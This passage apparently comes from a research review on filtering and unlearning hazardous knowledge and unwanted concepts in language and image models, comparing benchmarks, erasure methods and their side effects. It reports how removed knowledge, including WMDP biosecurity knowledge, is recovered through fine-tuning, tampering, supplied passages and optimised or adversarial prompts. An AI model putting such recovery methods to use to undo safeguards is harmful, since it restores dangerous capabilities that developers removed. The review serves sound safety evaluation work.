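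On the WMDP-Bio questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered model 34.7% and the weakly filtered model 33.9%. If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't have the answer, the unfiltered model could answer about 24% of the questions without guessing, and the strongly filtered one about 13%. Even the unfiltered model had rather little of this knowledge, so a more capable model would be a harder test of filtering. The weak filter hardly affected general knowledge, lowering the MMLU score from 45.7% to 44.7%.

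O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning better than models with any of the safeguards added after training. In most of Che and colleagues' edited models, a single training step restored much of the lost knowledge. The filtered models withstood about 9,000 times as much text as that step used, though the models and questions differed. Training on Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid representation rerouting, which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking.

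The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large barrier in itself, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. Good training material may be harder to get, since the WMDP material and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The filter did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the model was both trained further and given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the right passage for a model could read it themselves. For a hosted model, the ability to use supplied text can be an advantage, because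 the provider could give trusted users a database of the missing material and keep it from everyone else.

### Why did a style return more easily than a subject?

The results most likely differ because a model can assemble a style from visual features it has already learned. Photographs contain saturated colours, rough textures, flat surfaces and strong outlines, and much of a painter's style is a new combination of these. The influence of photographs on the Matisse and Lichtenstein pictures fits this explanation. By contrast, a model that can answer biology questions from an abstract may still have no way to work out an experimental result about a particular virus if that result was not in its training data.

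The pattern reverses when the material is supplied during generation instead of training. The filtered language models used a passage in the prompt well, but the photograph-trained model did not copy a reference picture's style well with StyleAligned. Understanding a passage is a general skill that the biology filter left intact, while copying a style from a single reference may depend on training on a lot of art.

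The two studies also set different standards for success. In *Opt-In Art*, a generated picture could win by having more convincing colours and brushwork than its rival, even if an expert would never have taken it for the artist's work. When real paintings were included in the comparison, people picked the photograph-trained model's pictures as closest to the artist only 17.5% of the time. WMDP-Bio tests hundreds of separate facts. A filtered language model would probably do quite well if it were trained on 20 articles about one narrow topic and tested only on that topic, which would be a fairer comparison with learning one style.

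Images can also require arbitrary details, such as a certain politician's face, that a model can't work out from general visual skill. Verma and colleagues did find higher imitation thresholds for faces than for art styles, but this is only weak support because they measured the likeness of faces and styles with different models.

### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction for text, to reconcile their results with two other studies in which filtering had backfired. They suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents. They don't expect it to work against propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, which need no precise information.

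Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave all the models the same safety training and fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems. The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding unsafe text rewritten with explanations of its context lowered the rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals brought it down to 25.1%, and educational texts about why the content was harmful brought it down to 20.0%.

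Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did the reverse and added toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on the same amount of clean web text, with or without added posts from 4chan, a forum known for its lack of restrictions. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

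| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than its clean counterpart only until researchers tried to detoxify it. Li and colleagues attribute this to how models share directions between concepts. In a toy model with more features than dimensions, a feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the training data grew. A concept with a more distinct direction is easier to detect and to subtract without disturbing other things. Strong steering still did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability to predict text, so the results with weak steering better support their approach. They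 also report that adversarial prompts succeeded less often against the strongly steered 4chan model (38.5%) than against its clean counterpart (46%), but with 200 prompts that difference could be chance.

O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on two models from Maini and colleagues. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of compliance. This supports the distinction between knowledge and propensities, though these models were much smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. If the distinction holds, an artist's style is probably a propensity, since it is a way of doing something rather than a set of precise facts.

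Rathi and Radford (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A model never trained on medical text can learn to refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words. Toxic remarks mostly use ordinary words, so a model trained on few of them has little basis for recognizing them.

In a test on medical material, filtering individual medical tokens out of the training data made a model easier to train to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training, without refusing more ordinary requests. A model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow questions about one and refuse questions about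 the other.

### Filtering single tokens

A useful document may contain only a few unwanted sentences, so dropping the whole document wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford, in work partly from Anthropic, therefore filtered medical content token by token while trying to preserve biology. They used medical features from a sparse autoencoder to label a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels to label the rest. In the stronger version of their method, a placeholder replaces each medical token.

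At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training computation to match the filtered model's performance on medical text. With document filtering, it needed about 1/30. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

Rathi and Radford's results on further training are less favourable to document filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. They counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered one. The model with token filtering needed 13 times as many as a model edited with RMU, but the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. One possible reason for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is that Rathi and Radford tested how well the models predicted medical text, which depends on vocabulary and style as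 well as facts, and a model may pick up the style quickly.

Commercial practice may lag behind this research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a filter for adult content and unnecessary personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work. This approach is closer to that of Stable Diffusion 2.0 than to that of *Deep Ignorance*.

### A cheaper substitute for retraining

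Filtering requires a developer to label the whole training set before training starts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar protection after training. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher.

Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When both models were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the English-only one. A new network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The models behaved alike before the Korean training, so the difference must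 have been in their weights.

This suggests a practical method. A developer suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary edit and then distils the edited model into a new network, which learns the behaviour without inheriting the weights. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\beta N$$

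Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ is its scale. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is the edited model, and with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1 it is a new network. Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more protection, but the student took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a perfectly filtered model with 60% to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

Those figures come from small models that had to forget Korean or multiplication and division. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing 2-billion-parameter model, the method slowed the return of WMDP knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.9 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller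 one could add the edit beforehand with little extra work. The same steps might work for an image generator, but a student model that had never learned Van Gogh's style could presumably still learn it from about 20 paintings.

### A matched experiment

*Opt-In Art* and *Deep Ignorance* differ in both the kind of model and the kind of material, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. An experiment could separate the two by testing both kinds of model with the same kinds of material. Using invented material would ensure that none of it had entered the training data from elsewhere.

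| Material | Image generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| A manner | An invented painter's style | An invented author's style |
| Arbitrary facts | The emblems of 1,000 invented towns, as pictures | The same emblems, described in words |

For each of the four cases, researchers would train one model with the material and one without it, and then edit the first to remove it. They would fine-tune the filtered and edited models on more and more examples, and count how many each needed to reach a fixed score:

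$$R = \frac{\text{examples needed by the filtered model}}{\text{examples needed by the edited model}}$$

An $R$ near 1 would mean that leaving the material out of training protected no better than editing it out later. If the edited model needed 10 examples and the filtered model needed 1,000, $R$ would be 100.

If the results so far depend on the kind of material, $R$ should be low for styles and high for emblems in both kinds of model. If they depend on the kind of model, $R$ should be low for image models and high for language models, whatever the material. As a stricter check, researchers could fine-tune on the emblems of 500 towns and test on those of the other 500, which only the edited model was ever trained on. A last condition would supply the material during generation, as a reference picture or a passage in the prompt.

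The photograph-trained generator took about 11,400 hours to train on a single graphics card, and each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 on a faster one. Tests with invented styles and emblems would not need models that large, and the language models in Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment had only 100 million parameters.

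## How does each field measure success, and what does it miss?

Counting how many examples a model needs to reach a fixed score is useful only if the score measures the right thing. Image and language researchers use different scores, and either kind can make an erasure look better than it is.

### Scoring pictures

Image researchers usually check that a concept is gone by running a classifier or detector on pictures generated from prompts that name it, or by using CLIP to score how well the pictures match the name. They often check that the model can still generate everything else by computing FID on pictures made from everyday captions.

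*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reports a CLIP score of 28.5 for the original model's pictures of Snoopy and 19.4 after its own method is applied. Such scores can rank methods, but no particular score means that Snoopy is gone. An average of 24 could come from pictures that all look a little less like him, or from half that still show him perfectly and half that don't show him at all.

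A detector's results are easier to interpret, but detectors make mistakes. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model as a detector, which compares each picture with three from the original model. On labelled test pictures, this detector was right 83.2% of the time for Disney characters and 82.5% for art styles.

The detector could do much worse if an edit changes how the concept looks. Suppose an edited model still draws Pikachu in 30 of 100 pictures, 10 in his usual form and 20 as a pencil sketch. If the detector finds 80% of the usual ones and 30% of the sketches, it detects 8 + 6 = 14 pictures, less than half of the 30.

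Most papers test the erasure of unsafe content on I2P, the set of user prompts released with Safe Latent Diffusion. Many of these prompts rarely produce the content that erasure is meant to remove. Moon and colleagues note that one detector rated only 2.8% of the resulting pictures as more than 50% likely to show nudity. Stable Diffusion produced unsafe pictures 64.7% of the time on their own prompts, compared with 33.9% on I2P.

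In *Unlearning or Concealment?*, Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) criticize FID and CLIP scores for evaluating only the finished image. They propose two scores that measure how readily an erased concept returns when the original model does the early denoising.

### Scoring text

Most language papers measure erasure by accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test that includes WMDP-Bio. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that a model is scored as correct if it gives the right option the highest probability, so it doesn't have to write anything. Researchers usually add MMLU to check general knowledge, and sometimes a measure of fluency.

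Language model researchers test models trained to refuse by having a person or another language model judge whether each reply complies with a harmful request. This measures a model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge, since a model that complies may still get the answer wrong.

A model can also score low on a multiple-choice test and still have the knowledge. Suppose an edit makes the letter A slightly more probable than the others on every question. The model then always picks A and scores about 25%, but it might still write the right answer if asked the question without options.

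*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using both multiple-choice and free-answer questions. A separate model judged whether each free answer implied the correct one, and 70% of the original model's did. After unlearning with RMU, multiple-choice accuracy was 27%, which, corrected for guessing, suggests that the model recalled about 3% of the answers. But 16% of its free answers were still correct, almost a quarter of the original rate. After unlearning with ELM, 38% of free answers were correct.

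Some of RMU's 16% may be lucky guesses, because the question in Fan and colleagues' printed example includes the options. Their main point still holds, because another method, NPO, had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy (28%) but answered only 2% of free-response questions correctly. NPO trains the model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer. The 2% partly reflects damage to the model, since its reply in the printed example was a repeated string of nonsense and its MMLU score was 46%, compared with 60% for RMU.

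Removal can carry over to free text. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) made a model unlearn claims from computer science, then tested it on 50 open questions. The average loss on the target answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59, meaning the model assigned them a much lower probability. This small check measured the probability of predetermined answers, not what the model would write.

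How much accuracy a prompt appears to recover also depends on how the model's answers are scored. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that an optimised prompt restored nearly all of an edited model's accuracy when scoring used the most probable answer letter, but very little when it used the text the model generated.

### Right answers without the question

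Some multiple-choice questions are easy to answer without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They also found that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the questions. All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, when independent guessing would produce about 20 such cases. O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions and based their main results on the remaining 868.

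| Model | All questions (%) | Removed questions (%) | Remaining questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

On the full test, the strong filter seems to work slightly better than the weak one, but the weak one seems to work better on the remaining questions. The correction may also discard some evidence of real knowledge, because a model that knows biology can sometimes tell which option is a true statement without seeing the question. As a second check, O'Brien and colleagues scored each option separately so the model could not compare them. The filtered models then did no better than chance.

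Shortcuts also complicate recovery tests. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice questions about fictional authors, and it improved on questions about other fictional authors. The model is older than these fictional authors, so it couldn't have already known about them and must have learned patterns in how the questions were written. Testing a recovery method on new questions therefore rules out answers copied from the fine-tuning questions, but not shortcuts.

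An edited model that scores 25% on WMDP-Bio could reach 46% just by learning to prefer long answer options. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the best input attacks raised the edited models to at most 39%, so shortcuts might account for those gains. Tampering raised the models edited with seven of the eight methods to 57% or more, which is higher than any of the three models scored when given only the answer options.

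Feng and colleagues also suspect that optimised prompts supply answers. They estimate that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to store enough answers to score 55%. But the attack they had in mind optimised its prompt on fewer than ten questions, which contain no information about the answers to the rest. Their experiment is also hard to interpret. A prompt optimised on a model that had memorised the test raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, but it may have drawn out knowledge that model already had.

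### Damage to neighbouring concepts

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark covers 33 concepts, made up of ten celebrities, ten art styles, ten characters and other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. It has six dimensions:

- removal of the concept, and the quality of the pictures
- how well pictures match their prompts, including the harmless parts of a prompt that names the concept
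- over-erasure of similar concepts
- prompts in other languages
- adversarial prompts
- computing cost

To test for over-erasure, Moon and colleagues generate ten pictures of each of the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to the target. The table gives averages over the four categories on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of pictures that show the concept.

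| Method | Target, in English | Target, in five other languages | Similar concepts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 48.9 | 59.2 | 13.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1 | 19.8 | 52.8 | 14.2 |
| UCE | 25.0 | 11.6 | 53.5 | 13.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8 | 8.6 | 50.2 | 16.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| MACE | 14.8 | 12.2 | 30.6 | 15.3 |
| ESD | 14.3 | 6.9 | 26.0 | 14.5 |
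| Receler | 8.6 | 2.8 | 31.6 | 15.2 |

No erasure method was best on every measure. ESD raised FID by only 1.3 but more than halved how often the model drew similar concepts recognisably, so a paper that reported only FID would have missed most of the damage. Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu and then tested the model on bananas, which are also yellow and whose name CLIP places near Pikachu. The original model drew a recognisable banana in 8 of 10 pictures, compared with 2 after erasure with ESD and 1 after erasure with Receler.

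UCE had the best average rank, but that average gives speed and picture quality as much weight as removal, where UCE came sixth of seven. It barely reduced the rate of unsafe content, from 64.7% to 60.3%.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped where the damage falls. They chose 25 kinds of object in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased concepts one at a time, made 500 pictures of each object, and measured the drop

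$$\Delta(c_e, c_j) = G_0(c_j) - G_{c_e}(c_j)$$

where $G_0(c_j)$ is how often a classifier recognises object $c_j$ in the original model's pictures, and $G_{c_e}(c_j)$ is the same rate after erasing $c_e$. Erasing the English springer spaniel badly affected the other dog breeds and left most other objects alone. The effects weren't symmetrical, so erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first.

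The exceptions were bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes, which the model drew worse no matter which concept Bui and colleagues erased. The original model drew these recognisably only about 60% of the time, so concepts that a model already draws unreliably seem to be easily damaged when others are erased. Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed the same pattern, with projectors in place of oboes.

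Replacing the springer with another breed preserved the other concepts best. A synonym also did little damage, but it failed to erase the springer.

Other benchmarks also show that erasing one concept damages related ones. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found damage to concepts that look like the erased one, are related to it in meaning or usually appear with it. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reported that erasing "red car" affected red buses, while erasing "car" left red cars intact. An erasure can therefore be too broad or too narrow, depending on how the developer words the target.

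Language researchers have run the same kind of check. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe, expert-level questions on subjects closely related to those in WMDP-Bio, and another 100 for cybersecurity. The table shows percentage accuracy for biology.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | School and college biology | Neighbouring questions |
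|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 69.1 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 25.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 33.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 |

After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored about one point lower on MMLU and 51 points lower on the neighbouring questions. O'Brien and colleagues also report the biology part of MMLU separately, and it fell by only three points. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so heavy damage to one narrow area barely changes the overall score.

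Only language models checked the neighbouring biology questions, and the unedited models answered nearly all of them correctly, so these questions are either much easier than those in WMDP-Bio or have stronger shortcuts to the answer.

A low score doesn't prove that the neighbouring knowledge is gone. When Diamant and colleagues put solved examples of neighbouring questions in the prompt, the score of the Zephyr-7B model treated with ELM rose from 28% to 93%, while the score of the one treated with RMU fell to 25%. ELM had evidently suppressed knowledge that the model still had, but the examples did not reverse RMU's damage.

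*RippleBench* (2025) measures damage to a language model as a continuous function of distance from the erased topic, and finds that unlearning is more local than a comparison of WMDP with MMLU suggests. This result is close to Bui and colleagues' for images, although each method had its own pattern of failure.

### Prompts in other languages

Developers usually use English to name the concept they erase. Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 prompts per concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. On average, both the edited models and the unedited model drew the target less often from the translated prompts than from the English ones, so a fair test compares each edited model with the unedited model in the same language.

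By that standard, most erasures carried over to other languages, but MACE's removal of unsafe content did not. MACE cut the rate of unsafe content in English from 64.7% to 34.4%, but in the other languages the rate was 32.2% without any edit and 35.4% after MACE. After Concept Ablation, which trains the model to treat a concept as a more general one, erased celebrities still appeared at a rate of 2.2% in English and 12.8% in translation.

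The test is fairly easy for characters, artists and celebrities, because a name like Pikachu or Van Gogh is spelled the same in all five languages. Unsafe content has no such fixed name, which may be why MACE failed on it. A language with a different script would be a harder test.

### One removal after another

Requests to remove concepts are likely to arrive over months or years. Lee, Mai and colleagues (*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025) erased 12 styles from one copy of Stable Diffusion and 12 objects from another, one at a time. After each removal, they tested the model on the erased concepts and on 12 styles and 8 objects they never erased.

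Concept Ablation worked well for the first request to erase a concept. As requests accumulated, the model still did not draw the erased concepts, but it lost the ability to draw others, and after twelve requests it produced no meaningful pictures. A benchmark that tracked only the erased concepts would have recorded success throughout. Erasing all the concepts together did far less harm, but the developer then had to start again from the original model for each new request.

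Lee and colleagues blame the distance that the weights travel from their original values. If $d$ is that distance and $L$ is the loss on retained concepts, then approximately

$$|\Delta L| \le \lVert \nabla L \rVert\, d + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H \rVert\, d^2$$

where $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss at the original weights and $H$ is its curvature. The slope is small for a well-trained model, so the second term dominates once the weights have moved far enough, and doubling the distance then roughly quadruples the possible damage. This is only an upper limit. It implies that a short move is safe, but a long one could still be harmless.

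In the experiments, removing concepts one at a time moved the weights much farther than removing them together, even with the same number of training steps. Penalising movement, updating only the most important weights, and merging separately edited models each reduced the distance and preserved more concepts.

Removing a concept still degraded related concepts the most. To protect them, Lee and colleagues removed the part of each update that would change the cross-attention keys and values of similar concepts. This preserved more of the other styles when a style was removed, and more of the other objects when an object was removed, than any of the general remedies did.

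*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* found that erasing the parts of a concept one by one removes it more thoroughly than erasing them together. Drift may also explain this result. If so, the stronger erasure comes from the same movement of the weights that harms everything else.

Language researchers studied sequential removal first. Lee and colleagues cite work on language models by Jang and colleagues (2022) and Chen and Yang (2023), and describe their own study as the first systematic one for image generation.

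### Which image tests would work for text?

Image researchers use a wider range of tests than language researchers, but their evaluation does not seem more mature. Upman and colleagues ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, and took most of the scores for competing methods from an earlier paper. Weng and colleagues used the same model, and Moon and colleagues used the closely related version 1.5. Results on these older models may not hold for current generators. Language researchers also use older models, such as the 2023 and 2024 models in Diamant and colleagues' work, but they have been more careful about shortcuts.

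Translation is the easiest test to adopt. The WMDP questions are in English, and translating them would require no new grading method because they are multiple-choice. Language models handle many more languages than Stable Diffusion's text encoder does, so an edit trained on English text has more ways to fail. The image results show that each score should be compared with the unedited model's score in the same language.

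Bui and colleagues' grid would also work for text. Researchers could take 25 narrow topics in biology, erase each one in turn and test all 25 after every erasure. This would show which topics are easily damaged and, when erasing one topic damages another, whether the reverse is also true. A single set of questions on neighbouring topics cannot show either.

Moon and colleagues test mixed prompts by listing the objects that a prompt names besides the erased concept and checking that each one appears in the picture. Language model research already has a partial counterpart in the BLUR benchmark, which, according to Diamant and colleagues, puts a question about erased knowledge and one about retained knowledge into the same prompt. A stricter version would request a long report in which one paragraph needs the erased knowledge, and grade the remaining paragraphs. A developer could repeat this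 test after each of a dozen removals, with some of the other paragraphs on neighbouring topics and some on distant ones, as Lee and colleagues did with styles and objects.

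## Do the differences come from images and text, or from architecture?

Stable Diffusion generates images by removing noise in steps, while Llama generates text by adding tokens in order. Most comparisons between image and language research set a diffusion model against an autoregressive one, so either the medium or the architecture could explain the results. Two less common kinds of model help separate these explanations. Autoregressive image generators produce an image token by token, and diffusion language models fill in a whole passage over several steps.

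| | Diffusion | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 | Janus-Pro, Liquid, Emu3-Gen, Infinity |
| Text | LLaDA, Dream | Llama, Zephyr, Gemma |

If a finding about Stable Diffusion also holds for Janus-Pro but fails for both kinds of language model, it probably depends on images. If it holds for LLaDA but fails for Janus-Pro, it probably depends on diffusion.

### Erasing from a model that draws token by token

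Janus-Pro represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, one for each small patch. A language model reads the prompt and predicts the tokens in order, and a decoder turns them into a picture. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAR*, tried to erase concepts from Janus-Pro with ESD, which trains negative guidance into the weights. When they applied ESD to randomly chosen patches, the pictures got worse, and after they erased one word, its synonyms could still produce the concept.

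They blame three features of Janus-Pro. It has no cross-attention layers to edit. Most image patches are unrelated to the concept, so training on them only does damage. Its language model also connects a concept to many related words, so erasing one of them has little effect.

EAR therefore trains on pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without. Several language models wrote the pairs, and image classifiers checked them. Training moves the edited model's activations for the prompt with the concept towards a frozen copy's activations for the prompt without it. EAR adds up the loss over a window of neighbouring patches before each update, and skips windows where the loss is already small. The best window was 24 patches for Van Gogh's style and 48 for churches.

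After 50 training steps, a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 8% of pictures and churches in 11%, down from 100% for both. FID on everyday captions rose from 25.4 to 32.3 after the Van Gogh edit and to 29.6 after the church edit, so the edits did some general damage.

EAR did much worse when others tested it. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) used its published code to erase the Coca-Cola logo, and the brand still appeared in 85.6% of pictures, compared with 87.8% before. Shakibania and colleagues think the problem lies in how EAR builds its training target. In Stable Diffusion, ESD's frozen copy makes its two predictions, with and without the prompt, for the same half-finished picture. According to Shakibania and colleagues, EAR compares predictions from two separately drawn pictures. By the 300th patch, one picture might show a red can and the other a beach, so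 the predictions for the next patch differ mainly because of the pictures, not the prompt.

Obliviate has the frozen copy draw one picture with the prompt, then reads that same picture twice, with the prompt and without it. For patch $k$ the target scores are

$$z_{\text{target}} = z(x_{<k}, \varnothing) - \eta\left[z(x_{<k}, c) - z(x_{<k}, \varnothing)\right]$$

where $x_{<k}$ is the picture so far, $c$ is the concept, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\eta$ is the strength. The scores $z$ are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so subtracting them amounts to dividing probabilities. The target for a token $w$ is then proportional to

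$$p(w|\varnothing)\left(\frac{p(w|\varnothing)}{p(w|c)}\right)^{\eta}$$

This is nearly the same formula that ELM uses to erase biology knowledge from language models, except that it uses an empty prompt where ELM uses a novice prefix. ELM does not have the problem of mismatched pictures, because its frozen copy processes the same fixed passage with each prefix.

Obliviate also trains on every patch of the picture at once. When Shakibania and colleagues trained on single patches, they had erased nothing after 40 steps, while training on full pictures worked within 20. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a majority of three vision-language models detected the Coca-Cola logo.

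| Model | Unedited | Negative prompt | Safe Latent Diffusion, adapted | EAR | Obliviate | FID before and after Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 94.6 | 73.6 | 84.4 | – | 5.2 | 14.2, 14.3 |
| Emu3-Gen | 98.7 | 58.1 | 91.4 | – | 4.1 | 12.1, 14.2 |
| Janus-Pro | 87.8 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 85.6 | 0.2 | 12.4, 11.8 |

Logos are easy to erase, but Obliviate reduced gory content on Janus-Pro only from 94.7% to 77.8%. Merging separate edits to erase several objects also worked less well as the number of objects grew. A classifier never recognised the erased objects when there were one or two, but it recognised them 47.6% of the time when there were five.

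Infinity, another autoregressive generator, draws the whole picture coarsely and then predicts more detail at each finer scale. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that adapting diffusion methods directly caused small errors that built up from one scale to the next until the picture collapsed. Their remedy resembles Obliviate's. During training, they give the edited model the picture that the original model drew for a neutral prompt, so both models predict the next scale from the same starting point.

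With this remedy in place, ESD's cross-attention version cut recognition of churches from 94.2% to 3.8%, but recognition of other objects also fell, from 76.0% to 58.1%. The method that Zhong and colleagues designed for Infinity cut recognition of churches to 4.4% and kept other objects at 75.7%. UCE, which solves for new cross-attention weights without training, surprisingly left churches at 92.8%, even though Infinity has cross-attention layers. Having these layers evidently doesn't guarantee that the edit will work, although Zhong and colleagues adapted UCE themselves and a better adaptation may exist.

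### Erasing from a model that fills in blanks

Diffusion language models such as LLaDA train on texts with a random share of the tokens hidden, and learn to predict the hidden tokens. To answer a question, the model starts with an answer that is all blanks and predicts every blank at once. The sampler keeps some of the predictions, and the model predicts the rest again until no blanks remain. The question stays visible throughout, in the same sequence as the answer, and every position can attend to every other.

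Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, make such a model treat a question as if it carried no information. They show a frozen copy a half-finished answer with the question blanked out. Given "The author's full name is" and no question, LLaDA still wrote a name, but not the one it had learned for that question. The edited model, which does see the question, trains towards this prediction:

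$$P_{\text{target}}(w) \propto p_{\theta^*}(w \mid \text{blank question},\, y_t)^{\tau}$$

Here $y_t$ is the half-finished answer and $\theta^*$ is the frozen weights. $\tau$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the target is the frozen copy's prediction, and at 0 it is uniform over the vocabulary. If only two tokens were possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a $\tau$ of 0.5 would change these to about 0.67 and 0.33.

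Lee and colleagues relate their method to ESD. Their target at $\tau = 1$ only removes the effect of the question, while ESD goes further and trains the model to reverse the effect of the concept's name.

They compared it with six methods from autoregressive models, replacing the usual loss with the one for guessing blanks. Among these, WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO. The table shows results on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and 100 is a perfect match.

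| Method | LLaDA, to forget | LLaDA, to keep | Dream, to forget | Dream, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 87.0 | 95.4 | 96.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.8 | 36.1 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| Gradient difference | 53.3 | 67.6 | 42.6 | 78.3 |
| NPO | 37.2 | 72.6 | 36.1 | 74.2 |
| SimNPO | 48.5 | 80.4 | 29.7 | 85.3 |
| WGA | 12.2 | 69.6 | 37.0 | 82.1 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 79.6 | 51.7 | 85.2 |
| New method, $\tau = 0$ | 6.9 | 86.8 | 19.1 | 90.4 |
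| New method, $\tau = 0.5$ | 9.8 | 85.3 | 15.8 | 93.1 |
| New method, $\tau = 1$ | 3.4 | 51.1 | 19.9 | 90.3 |

The converted methods all worked to some extent, so methods for unlearning text don't require a model that writes from left to right. The new method did better on both models, except that at $\tau = 1$, the setting closest to ESD, it badly damaged knowledge LLaDA should have kept. On a second benchmark, which covers real subjects such as Bruce Lee, however, $\tau = 1$ did less damage than $\tau = 0$. LLaDA's score on neighbouring facts fell from 55.1 to 43.1 at $\tau = 1$ and to 33.0 at $\tau = 0$. The converted methods lowered it to between 24.6 and 26.1.

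A low score on the forgotten questions can mean nonsense, a refusal or a fluent mistake, and Lee and colleagues point out that the usual scores treat all three alike. At $\tau = 0$ the model often wrote nonsense or nothing. At $\tau = 1$ it wrote fluently but got the facts wrong, for example naming Bruce Willis as the star of *Enter the Dragon*.

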